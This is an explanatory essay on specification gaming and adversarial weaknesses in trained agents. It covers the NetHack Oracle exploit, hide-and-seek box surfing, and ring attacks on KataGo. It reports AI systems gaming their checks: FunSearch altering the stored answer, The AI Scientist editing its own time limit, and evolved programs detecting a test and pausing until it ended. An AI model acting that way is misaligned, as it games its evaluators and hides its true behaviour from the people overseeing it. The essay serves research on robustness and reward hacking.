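### Winning inside a copy of Doom

Some training environments are made by machine learning. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber (2018) wanted to train an agent for the shooter *Doom* without running the game for every practice attempt. One neural network learned to compress each picture from the game into a short list of numbers, and a second learned to predict the next list from the previous ones. Together they formed a rough copy of *Doom* in which a small controller could practise.

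In the copy, the agent found a way of moving that kept the monsters from shooting any fireballs during some of its attempts. When a fireball began to form, the agent could move in a way that extinguished it. The real game has no such mechanism, as Dharna and colleagues explain. The second network was trained on recorded play, and its predictions were reliable only in situations resembling the recordings. By moving in unusual ways, the agent reached situations where the predictions were wrong in its favour. The controller could also read the network's internal state, which gave it something like access to the game engine's memory, whereas a human player sees only the screen.

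Ha and Schmidhuber had assumed that their copy of the game would be accurate wherever the agent went. They made the copy's predictions more random so that a trick relying on one particular error would no longer work every time. Such a fault doesn't come from a wrong line of code, so a programmer can't fix it by correcting one. Recording more play helps only if the recordings include the odd movements that the agent will discover later.

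The same problem occurs with physical hardware as well as in simulations. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell (2002) used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best, to build an electronic oscillator on a reconfigurable circuit board. They wanted a steady signal of 25,000 cycles a second and deliberately left out capacitors, which normally set the frequency. One circuit got a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency was unstable. The algorithm had made a radio receiver that used the board's tracks as an aerial and amplified signals from computers in the laboratory. Those signals were steady enough to score well over the two thousandths of a second that the scoring program sampled. A longer sample would have revealed the instability, and shielding the board would have blocked the signals from the computers, but the researchers had no reason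 to consider either until they found the radio.

### The Oracle that wasn't there

One of the strangest exploits in the 2026 collection came from the NetHack agents trained with Llama 2's judgments. Klissarov and colleagues also tested their method on a task in which the agent had to find the Oracle, a character several levels down. The only reward in the task was 50 for finding her. Nobody had reported real progress on it without showing the agent recordings of expert play. When the researchers added the language model's reward to the task's reward, the agent succeeded in about 30% of attempts according to their paper, and 40% according to Dharna and colleagues.

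The researchers then found that the agent stayed on the first level and searched for a yellow mold, a kind of monster. It killed and ate the mold, which made its character hallucinate. In NetHack, monsters keep changing appearance to a hallucinating player. The agent stayed near monsters until one happened to look like the Oracle. The program that awarded the 50 points checked only whether a picture of the Oracle was next to the agent, so it recorded a success.

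The task's designers assumed that whatever appears on the screen is really there, which is true in NetHack unless the character is hallucinating. A repaired version of the task could check the game's own record of where the Oracle is, or refuse to count a success during a hallucination. Klissarov and colleagues call the result "misalignment by composition". The language model's reward produced sensible play by itself, and the task reward had never caused unintended behavior in any agent, but combining the two led the agent to the exploit.

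The fault had been in this NetHack environment since researchers began training agents in it in 2020, but Dharna and colleagues report that the earlier algorithms never found it. Those agents played too poorly to trigger it. To collect the undeserved reward even once, an agent has to survive, find the right monster, kill it, eat it, and then stay close to other monsters for long enough. Until it does all this, it doesn't receive the 50 points, so training has nothing to reinforce. An agent that plays better in general will eventually complete the sequence by accident. Klissarov and his co-authors suspected that the language model's reward had made their agent a better explorer, and so more likely to come across the rare parts of the game.

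A designer who had tested the Oracle task with every algorithm available in 2021 would therefore have found no exploit and might have concluded that none existed. Krakovna and colleagues had warned in 2020 that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole where a poorer one produces something closer to what the designer wanted.

However, greater ability does not always make cheating more likely. Another agent in Dharna and colleagues' collection learned *Minecraft* from videos of people playing, and then practised by reinforcement learning. If a player clicks an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, a useless phantom of the item appears in the inventory. The reward counted the phantom as a real item. The agent learned to make phantom crafting tables, but without a real one it could not make a wooden pickaxe, or anything that requires one. A version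 trained only on the first few minutes of people's games, when they make tables and simple tools properly, did not end up doing this. The researchers think it had learned the basic steps well enough to go on to items worth more, which cannot be made with a phantom table. In the Oracle task there was no further reward to earn, so a more capable agent would have gained nothing by giving up the trick.

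### Backwards up an endless staircase

Human players look for gaps like these on purpose. Speedrunners compete to finish a game as fast as possible, often by skipping parts that the designer meant to be compulsory. Players call this sequence breaking. The term dates from January 2003, when a player named Steven Banks posted a way to collect two items in *Metroid Prime* without first fighting Thardus, a rock monster that was supposed to block the way to both.

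A famous trick in Nintendo's *Super Mario 64* (1996) shows how such a break can work. The designers meant the staircase to the final level to keep out players who had collected fewer than 70 stars. Those players can climb it forever without reaching the top, because the program keeps moving Mario back down when he reaches certain steps.

To get through, the player turns Mario's back to the top of the stairs, starts a long jump, and pulls the control stick the other way so that he drifts backwards. A long jump multiplies Mario's current speed by 1.5. The program then limits the result to 48, but it stores backward speed as a negative number, which is never greater than 48, so backward speed has no limit. Mario lands almost at once because a higher step is right behind him, and the player immediately jumps again. Ten jumps would multiply his speed by about 58 if nothing slowed him in between.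 The program checks his position only so many times a second, so when he is fast enough he passes over the steps that would have sent him back and reaches the door.

The programmers had assumed that anyone doing a long jump would be moving forwards. Nintendo fixed this in a 1997 Japanese re-release, in which Mario loses any backward speed when he lands from a long jump. Speedrunners kept using the older version.

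The people who worked this out knew the staircase's purpose and chose to ignore it. They compete in separate categories according to which tricks each category allows.

### What the anecdotes can prove

Most of these cases became public because someone looked for them. Dharna and colleagues present 26 accounts from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are newly documented, and the other 10 come from interviews, papers and other public statements. Some of the 16 involve experiments that were already known, but the researchers supplied new details.

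The collection is a sequel to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which gathered 32 stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In one story, retold in the sequel, an experimenter rewarded creatures for moving quickly, hoping they would learn to walk, but got tall, rigid towers that fell over. In another, researchers tested mutated programs in isolation and removed any that copied themselves faster than their parents. The programs evolved to detect the test and stop copying themselves until it was over.

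Both groups asked for surprises, so nobody reported agents that behaved as intended. The 2026 call for contributions requested stories in which AI surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection. Neither collection shows how many projects its cases were drawn from. The 26 cases would represent about one project in 40 if they came from a thousand projects, but about one in 40,000 if they came from a million. The collections therefore do not support the claim in *AI Finds A Way* that such behaviour is "commonplace", though it may be true.

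The collections may well leave out more than they include. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers tend to see an exploit as an obstacle, so they fix the bug, run the experiment again and don't mention it in the published paper. The collections also miss surprises that nobody noticed. The StarCraft team's reward curve, for example, looked like ordinary progress until somebody watched the agents play.

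Retellings also change the details. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game, although the original post shows a browser game. Krakovna and colleagues describe its targets as an extra reward given to help the agent learn, but OpenAI used the game's own score. This second difference affects the lesson, because adding a bad reward is a different mistake from trusting an existing score.

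Anecdotes are good evidence that something is possible. If one agent earns the reward by hallucinating the Oracle, then agents don't have to reach her to earn it. Anecdotes are also informative when different methods find the same trick. An evolutionary algorithm found that a six-legged robot could move upside down without using its feet. Years later, a reinforcement-learning method found that a simulated humanoid could slide along on its hips with its feet hardly touching the ground. The researchers had believed that moving without foot contact was impossible. Such different algorithms are unlikely to share a quirk that explains both results, so the trick probably comes from the task.

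### From stories to rates

To measure how often agents game their specifications, a researcher has to count all the attempts, including those in which nothing went wrong. This matters especially for language models that write and run code, because their programs can interfere with the software that grades them. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that used a language model to search for mathematical constructions, found where the correct answer was stored in the computer's memory and changed it to something easier to match. The AI Scientist, a system that runs its own machine learning experiments, hit a two-hour time limit and tried to edit its code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. Dharna and colleagues got both stories from the researchers involved, who remembered the striking cases but did not give a total number of runs.

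EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment that could supply such totals. EleutherAI, which researches open language models, built a set of about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit to study when models start to cheat during training and whether researchers can detect or prevent it. Getting models to cheat through reinforcement learning was harder than the group expected. It suspects this is because Qwen 3, the model family it started with, tends not to carry a habit of cheating from one coding problem to the next. When the group instead trained models directly on examples, OpenAI's GPT-OSS family carried the habit over much more readily.

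The cheating rate in one family of models may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in another, even on the same problems. A low rate is also hard to interpret, because the model may have had no tendency to cheat, or training may have failed to bring the tendency out, as the earlier NetHack agents failed to find the mold. Any measured rate is specific to the model, how it was trained, and the exploits the researchers knew to look for.

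## How competition between learning agents keeps producing new strategies

Once the agent in CoastRunners had found the lagoon where it could score by circling, it had no reason to look for another strategy. The targets reappeared on the same schedule however often it hit them, and the other boats never learned to block its way. If they had, circling would eventually have stopped working, and the agent would have needed a new way to score.

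When a single agent learns, the expected reward *u*(*s*) of a strategy *s* depends only on the rules and the scoring, so neither the reward nor the best strategy changes during training. When several agents learn at once, agent *i* chooses its own strategy *s*ᵢ to maximise *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ), where *s*₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' strategies. The *s*ᵢ that does best against a particular *s*₋ᵢ is called a best response, and it can change when the other agents change their strategies.

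Invented figures for a game of hide-and-seek illustrate this. Suppose hiders who build a fort stay hidden 90% of the time against seekers who chase on foot, but only 30% against seekers who use a ramp to climb in. Hiders who lock the ramps away first have less time to build, and stay hidden 80% of the time against either kind of seeker. While the seekers only chase, locking the ramps lowers the hiders' success rate by ten percentage points, so training discourages it. Once the seekers learn to climb, locking the ramps raises that rate by fifty points. A designer who tested the hiders' options against chasing seekers would correctly conclude that locking ramps isn't worth the time, but that conclusion would no longer hold once the seekers learned to climb.

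When a learning agent adapts, it changes the situation for the other agents. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, call each such change a challenge and the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum. Researchers often arrange a curriculum by hand, moving an agent from easy tasks to hard ones, but nobody arranges the challenges in an autocurriculum.

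Leibo and his co-authors imagine someone playing alone on a Go board, placing black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best strategy is to line the edge of the board with stones, and a player who has worked that out has nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent who places white stones for the same purpose turns the exercise into Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

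Opponents also help agents discover complicated tricks, which agents rarely perform by chance. This difficulty kept the early NetHack agents from finding the Oracle exploit. Researchers usually deal with it by making the agent sometimes take actions that don't look best at the time. Leibo and colleagues point out that adapting opponents lead an agent into unfamiliar situations even if it always does what has worked best so far, because they keep changing what works.

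### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes agents trained at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena. Each game had one to three hiders and one to three seekers. The arena contained randomly generated walls and rooms, two movable ramps, and three to nine movable boxes, at least three of them long. An agent could move, grab and drag the nearest object in front of it, or lock an object in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. An agent could see others only if they were within a 135-degree cone in front of it and nothing blocked its view.

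Each game lasted 240 steps. The seekers could not move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Neither team received any reward during this period. After that, the hiders received +1 whenever all were out of sight and −1 whenever a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. An agent that strayed too far outside the 18-by-18-metre play area received a penalty of 10. No part of the reward depended on touching a box or a ramp.

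The agents trained by self-play. At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to push boxes together or against walls and lock them there, making a fort the seekers could not enter. Chasing was useless against a good fort, so the seekers now had a reason to use the ramps, which had been in the arena from the beginning. They took another 75 million games to learn to drag a ramp to the fort, climb it and jump in. The hiders needed only about 10 million more to learn to move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them before building. They may have been quicker because they already knew how to drag and lock things.

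The researchers thought this would be the last stage, but the seekers could still climb a locked ramp even though they could not move it. After about 380 million games in all, they learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it across the arena to the fort. The team called this box surfing. In response, the hiders learned to lock all the boxes as well as the ramps before building the fort. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* dates this change to about 458 million games.

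This last defence did not fully work. The hiders' rewards kept falling after they discovered it, probably because a lone hider or a pair often ran out of time to lock everything. Teams of three locked 36% more boxes than a hider working alone.

### Surfing, running away and losing the ramps

Box surfing came from a combination of rules, much as mine climbing did in *Deus Ex*. Agents moved by applying a force to themselves, and the program allowed this even when they weren't touching the ground. Grabbing an object bound the agent to it, so an agent that stood on a box and grabbed it could push itself along and take the box with it. Dharna and colleagues count surfing as a bug in the physics simulator, but by the researchers' own explanation, the simulator was following the movement rule as they had written it.

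An earlier trick worked because the first versions of the arena went on forever. The hiders used their head start to grab something to hide behind, then ran backwards with it, away from the seekers, for the rest of the game. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders always won this way, but Packt Hub, summarising OpenAI's announcement, reports that it happened only "in rare cases" when there was no penalty for leaving the play area. The two accounts may refer to different versions of the arena. The team put up walls and added the penalty.

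The hiders then learned to force a ramp through the wall and out of the arena by pushing it into a corner at a particular angle. This protected a fort even better than locking the ramp, since the seekers could no longer climb it. The seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at a particular angle. Unlike surfing, these two tricks look like glitches, because they depended on errors in how the simulator handled contact between solid objects.

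### What the team had expected

According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's researchers had predicted that the agents would chase, hide and build forts, and none of the first four stages surprised them. They had not foreseen box surfing. OpenAI said in its announcement that the agents found strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

The designers had chosen every object in the arena and every action an agent could take, and they had watched the agents play more than 100 million games. About 270 million games passed between the start of ramp defence and the start of surfing, more than twice as many as the first four stages combined. Someone who stopped training after 300 million games would have had no reason to doubt that ramp defence was the final strategy.

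The team also made a more specific prediction about a variant of the game, which proved wrong. Fifty pieces of food lay scattered over the middle of the arena. Each time either of the two seekers collected a piece, the seekers gained 3 points and the three hiders lost 3. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much food as possible. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with long boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance, then fetched a box as soon as they had finished. The researchers had frozen the seekers to give the hiders a head start, apparently without considering that the hiders could still push them.

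In a hide-and-seek game, researchers tried several versions of a penalty that kept hiders away from the outer walls, and the hiders trapped the seekers under every version. When the penalty applied throughout the game, the hiders stayed near the centre and used a long box to push the seekers towards the corner. Learning this took about twice as much training.

In another variant, a piece of food disappeared when a hider ate it, and a new piece appeared elsewhere in a central square. The hiders built a fort around the whole square when its sides were a fifth as long as the arena's, but when they were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. A designer could probably have guessed both strategies but would have had trouble predicting the size at which the agents would switch.

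### The same game with less training

Which strategies appear also depends on training details unrelated to the rules, such as how many short excerpts of play the algorithm collects before each adjustment to the policy. With 64,000 excerpts, the agents reached ramp defence after 132 million games and 34 hours. With 32,000, they needed about as many games but more hours. With 16,000 or 8,000, they did not reach it within the number of games the team allowed.

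During training, the part of the algorithm that estimates future rewards could see the whole arena, including what the agents could not see. When Baker and colleagues removed this extra information and used the same amount of computing, the agents learned to use ramps but never learned to defend against them. Designers who ran a small trial to find out which strategies the game allows could therefore have missed half of the stages, even with the same rules.

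Agents also developed more strategies when the arena varied. With random walls, even one hider and one seeker went through all six stages. Without the walls, full-sized teams went through only four, and one hider and one seeker stopped at two, with the hider running away behind a box that it carried as a shield. It seems that agents had to play in many different layouts before the more elaborate strategies earned rewards often enough to be learned.

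### Exploring without an opponent

To test whether competition was responsible, the researchers also trained agents with no opponents and rewarded them for novelty. An agent that had reached a state *N* times received 0.1/√*N* for reaching it, so the reward shrank with each visit. When the program counted only the positions of boxes, the agents moved the boxes a good deal. When it also counted rotation and speed, or everything an agent could observe, they moved the boxes much less. With so many ways for a state to be new, an agent could collect rewards without doing anything interesting, like the *Pokémon* agent that stood watching the water.

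A designer who rewards novelty has to decide in advance which kinds of novelty matter. The hide-and-seek researchers did not have to, because hiders benefited from moving a box as soon as it could keep a seeker out.

The comparison has weaknesses. How far the boxes move is only a rough measure of whether an agent is using them well, and counting states is the simplest method of its kind. A more elaborate one did slightly better. Baker and colleagues also gave trained agents five new tasks. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than the novelty-seekers and untrained agents on three of them. Another task was to build a shelter around a cylinder. The hide-and-seek agents had built shelters over hundreds of millions of games, yet they learned this task slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch. What they had learned about building shelters was closely tied to hide-and-seek.

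### Surprises within the rules

Programs trained to beat opponents have also surprised experts in games that people have studied for decades or centuries. In 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. In the second game, which AlphaGo won, its 37th move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press on it. Go players learn to make this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Some people thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake.

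Its creators had not expected the move either. Marc Lanctot, who had worked on the program and was watching from London, told Dharna and colleagues that he and his co-workers spent the next hour or two trying to work out what the plan might be. David Silver, another of its developers, attributed such moves to self-play, which adds one small discovery to another, millions of times over. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them in favour of its own.

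The poker program Libratus won with a strategy that experts had known about and dismissed. In 2017 it beat leading professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em, in which a player may bet everything at any time. With 100 dollars in the pot, people would usually bet between 25 and 100 dollars, or perhaps 150 for a bold bet, but Libratus sometimes bet around 10,000. Noam Brown, one of its creators, said strong players had ignored these "overbets" because they associated them with bad players who went all in for no reason.

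An overbet can be hard to answer because it lets the bettor bluff much more often before calling becomes profitable. Suppose the pot holds 100 dollars and the bettor has either an unbeatable hand or nothing. An opponent who calls a 100-dollar bet risks 100 to win 200, so calling breaks even if a third of such bets are bluffs. An opponent who calls a 10,000-dollar bet risks 10,000 to win 10,100, and breaks even only if nearly half of them are bluffs. The bettor still has to get the proportion right, since someone who always bluffs is easy to beat. The bad players made large bets without the right mix of strong hands and bluffs. The professionals lost to Libratus even though the researchers gave them a record each evening of every hand it had held that day. Overbets have since become much more common in high-stakes games.

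### Germany goes to sea

Diplomacy is a board game in which players run the European powers before the First World War and reveal their orders at the same time. In a variant called Gunboat Diplomacy, they may not talk to each other. Meta's program Diplodocus, released in 2022, learned this variant by reinforcement learning with a good deal of guidance from human play. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop a related program at Meta, described Diplodocus's play to Dharna and colleagues.

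Playing Germany, traditionally an army power, Diplodocus built mostly fleets in the early game and went after Scandinavia. Fleets are of little use for defending Germany, so France could attack across a weak border. Most French players did not, because they thought a naval Germany was no threat to them. In another game, Diplodocus played England and abandoned its entire homeland, so it could not build new units. It later fought its way back and finished in an extremely strong position. Zijlstra noticed that Diplodocus often gave up areas that people consider vital in order to seize others that were easier to defend.

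The German opening is good only while France holds back, so its value depends on the other players' strategies, *s*₋ᵢ, as much as on the rules. If enough French players learned to attack, it could become a bad opening without any change to the rules. Zijlstra now heads for safe areas such as Scandinavia more readily when under attack. He suspects that playing the whole German opening would improve his average results, but he still won't do it because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he could have done well in.

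Dharna and colleagues suggest a general difference between people and trained agents. Reinforcement learning favours whatever strategy has the highest expected reward, while human experts tend to keep a margin of safety. The evidence is a few striking cases, and one of the main sources is recalling games from memory. But if the suggestion is right, designers could anticipate some surprises by looking at strategies that good players already know but avoid as too risky.

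### Whether the novelty runs out

Baker and colleagues write that multi-agent self-play in a rich enough world "could lead to open-ended growth in complexity", but they concede that their own arena probably has no more than six stages. The team had put in ramps and boxes too high to climb without one, and had made it possible for agents to lock both. The agents combined these in ways nobody had planned, but every stage after the first used objects that a designer had put there for agents to move and lock. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist who was not involved, told Quanta Magazine that he saw "no groundbreaking methods here", and that the result was hardly surprising after what agents had done in the video games *Dota 2* and *StarCraft II*.

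Leibo and colleagues also doubted that autocurricula would supply enough new challenges by themselves. In a game with few strategies, learners will probably settle into an equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. In other games they may cycle through the same strategies, as rock-paper-scissors players would if each kept switching to whatever beat the other's last choice. Agents can also forget how to beat an old strategy once their opponents stop using it, and then have to relearn how when the strategy returns. Developers guard against this by training agents against many of their own earlier versions as well as the latest one.

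Researchers cannot easily tell whether competing agents are still finding new strategies. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, both sides can improve at the same rate while their rewards stay flat, just as they would if neither were improving. Rating an agent against earlier versions can show that it has improved, but not whether it has found a new strategy or got better at an old one. The hide-and-seek researchers tracked the stages by measuring how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked. Choosing such statistics requires some idea of what to look for, and these could have missed a strategy that did not involve moving or locking objects.

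### Language models that play against themselves

Since 2025, several groups have trained large language models by having them play games against copies of themselves. The game program determines the winner, so nobody has to judge the model's answers. One method, SPIRAL, used three hand-written two-player text games. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) reports that another, MARSHAL, used tic-tac-toe, a very small form of poker and a reduced version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. Both groups reported that this training also improved the models' reasoning outside the games.

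Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GameSmith* that both also concluded they were limited by the supply of new games. Leibo and his co-authors had hoped that autocurricula would spare researchers the endless work of building new environments, which they called "the problem problem". But once two copies of a model have both mastered tic-tac-toe, they can't challenge each other any further.

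Li's group had language models write the games. One model writes the rules, and another writes the code that decides which moves are legal and who has won. Neither model can alter the code that assigns rewards or keeps hidden information hidden. A model from a different family then programs the same rules without access to the first version, and the researchers run both programs with the same random numbers and the same moves. They reject the game if the outcomes differ. This check catches programs that depart from the written rules, but it doesn't catch rules that allow an unintended strategy, because two programs that follow those rules would both allow it.

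The method produced 26 new games, which together with the three from SPIRAL made 29 families of variants. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on records of a larger model playing these games against itself. The small model's average score on 13 reasoning tests rose from 45.5 to 62.5, and further training by its own self-play raised it to 64.9. Training on the same amount of text from only the three original games raised the score to 60.6, and training on the larger model's work on problems that were not games raised it to 60.8. Most of the improvement therefore came from imitating a stronger model, with about two points from the greater variety of games and another two and a half from self-play. Li and colleagues did find that the benefit grew with the number of game families. The tests covered subjects such as mathematics and logic, so they did not measure whether the models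 discovered new strategies in the games.

Other groups have removed the games and let the model set its own problems. In R-Zero, one copy of a model, the Challenger, learns to pose problems that another copy, the Solver, can only just solve. The problems should get harder as the Solver improves, creating an autocurriculum that isn't limited by a designer's ideas, but in practice progress levels off. *SPADE* (2026) refers to R-Zero's "plateau" and says that a later system, PasoDoble, kept improving beyond it by drawing its problems from a store of existing knowledge.

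The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports a study in which such training collapsed unless the researchers controlled what entered the training data and tied the reward to something real. It also reports that long conversations between copies of a language model drift towards the same few patterns, whatever the starting topic. Another survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), warns that self-play can produce brittle skills and that agents in multiplayer games may get worse before they get better.

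In the hide-and-seek game, the simulator determined whether a seeker could see a hider, and the teams could not change the result by agreeing on a different one. A Challenger and a Solver that also grade their own work have no such external check. They can accept badly posed problems or wrong answers while their scores keep rising.

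## Why a strong player can still have a weakness nobody has seen

Even when a simulator decides who wins, self-play tests a strategy only against copies or earlier versions of the same agent. If none of these opponents exploits a bad habit, the agent doesn't lose games because of it, so training leaves it in place. The agent may still have the habit when it can beat every human player.

### The most any opponent could win

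Rock-paper-scissors is small enough that we can calculate exactly how much an opponent can win from a given player. Count a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, and suppose a player chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the time and loses 30% of the time, so they gain an average of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 per game. Always playing rock would gain nothing on average, and always playing scissors would lose 0.1. Mixing the three can't do better than the best of them, so 0.1 per game is the most any opponent can expect to win from this player.

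A player's exploitability is the amount by which the best possible opponent's average winnings against it exceed the value of the game. The value is what that opponent would win on average if both sides played perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, the value is zero. A player who chooses each move with probability one third has an exploitability of zero, and two such players are in equilibrium.

A player that favors rock would not show this weakness against a copy of itself, because the two break even on average. A learning agent could still discover it by playing paper more often and noticing that its results improve. With only three moves available, it soon tries them all. But Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and a program that trains by self-play sees only the few that two players with its own habits tend to reach.

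### A perfect record against earlier versions

Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock, so nobody can rank the three from weakest to strongest. Game theorists call such a relation non-transitive. In games with this property, an agent can beat all its predecessors and still lose easily to a different opponent.

Suppose the first version of an agent always plays rock and the second always plays paper. The third plays paper 50% of the time, scissors 40% and rock 10%. It wins an average of 0.1 per game against the first version and 0.3 against the second, so its developers see steady progress. But an opponent who always plays scissors would win an average of 0.4 per game from it, four times as much as anyone could win from the player who slightly favoured rock.

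*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) describes how common such cycles are by picturing all the strategies for a game arranged inside a spinning top. Height represents general strength, and the width at each height represents the number of cycles among strategies of that strength. The top is wide in the middle, where many styles beat one another in circles, and narrows towards the point where the best players are. The researchers proved that a broad class of games has this shape and checked it in nine two-player games. They also concluded that an agent needs to train against a varied population of opponents to get past the wide part.

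Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that a program far above human level can lose to weak players. Some of the same researchers had already attacked much less capable agents.

### Simulated wrestlers

An adversarial policy is a strategy for making a particular opponent play badly. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) looked for such strategies in contests between simulated humanoid robots, including a penalty shootout and a bout in a round arena. Another group had trained and released the robots' policies. Each policy had learned by self-play against randomly chosen old versions of its opponent for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps, so it had already faced some variety in its opponents.

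Gleave's team froze one of these policies, the victim, and trained a new agent, the attacker, to beat it. The attacker could affect the victim only by moving its own body, not by tampering with the victim's observations. The team found attackers that worked. Wang and colleagues explain that an attacker can often win these contests just by causing the victim to make small changes to its movements.

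However, the victims were worse than humans at these sports, so their weakness might have been ordinary incompetence. The researchers needed a clearly competent victim, so they chose KataGo.

### Beating KataGo without playing well

In Go, a group of stones with no empty point next to it is captured, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, searches through possible continuations using a neural network that proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. By one later estimate, KataGo needs only 64 visits to be superhuman.

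Wang's team trained an attacker in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. The attacker began with random play and would have lost every game to the full program. The team therefore started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones each time it won often enough.

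The first successful attacker was trained with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. Because this could look like a technicality, the team barred KataGo from passing while the result was still open. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games, and the team trained another.

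The new attacker, trained with about 14% as much computation as KataGo, found a real weakness. As *Adversarial policies in Go* explains, it first builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround them. KataGo's stones form a ring, which the attacker then surrounds. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not detect the danger, and it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until about a move before it loses the whole ring.

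At 4,096 visits, where it plays well beyond the level of the best humans, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and Go is treated as an even game, its exploitability at that setting was at least 0.95 out of a possible 1. With more search KataGo lost less often, but it still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

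Human amateurs beat the same attacker that beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs. This cycle runs from near the bottom of the spinning top to what looked like its tip. The spinning top picture could still hold if KataGo was further from perfect play than its results suggested, but then a record of beating everyone is poor evidence of being near the tip.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it to practise and analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited this weakness. Perhaps people who consult a superhuman program rarely try shapes that a good player would avoid.

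People could learn the trick by studying the attacker's games. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, did so and beat a highly ranked KataGo bot in 14 of 15 games on a public server, according to *Human games*. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, though a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

### Why so much practice missed it

David Wu, who created KataGo, explained the weakness in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work on the problem. Rings of stones are rare in self-play, so the network gets too few examples to learn how to handle them, and what it learns about ordinary fights between large groups does not carry over well enough. Rings also come in a vast number of kinds, which differ in size, in whether the stones inside can survive, and in how many empty points each group has left. An attacker stops searching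 after finding one or two kinds that work, so the others remain undiscovered.

This also explains why the weakness lasted so long. KataGo did not build rings against itself often enough to be penalized for misjudging them, and presumably neither did other programs trained the same way. The attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without having trained against either program. Those rates are low, but the attacker is a very weak player and was predicting its opponents' replies as if they were KataGo. People using the trick by hand have beaten both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai.

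### Three attempts at repair

In December 2022, Wu began to repair the weakness by starting 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from positions where the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits. After Wang's team trained the attacker further, it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

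In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of Wu's repair and two other repairs. One of the two was an arms race lasting nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it stopped improving, playing 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the hardened KataGo. The last KataGo beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, losing only a few percent of games.

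The other repair replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by building up from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that the network might evaluate a group's safety using a local rule that fails for large groups. Tseng's team trained a new program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. The program reached the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals.

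The team then trained new attackers against all the repaired programs. The results in the table come from their paper, except for the 27%, which comes from their summary in *Beyond the Board*.

| Repaired program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
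| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, ninth attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

All but one of these attacks used a ring. To a human, the rings differ only slightly and are about equally easy to defend against. KataGo had learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea, which a person can explain to a novice. Because the transformer failed too, convolutional networks were probably not the cause, and the researchers suspect self-play itself.

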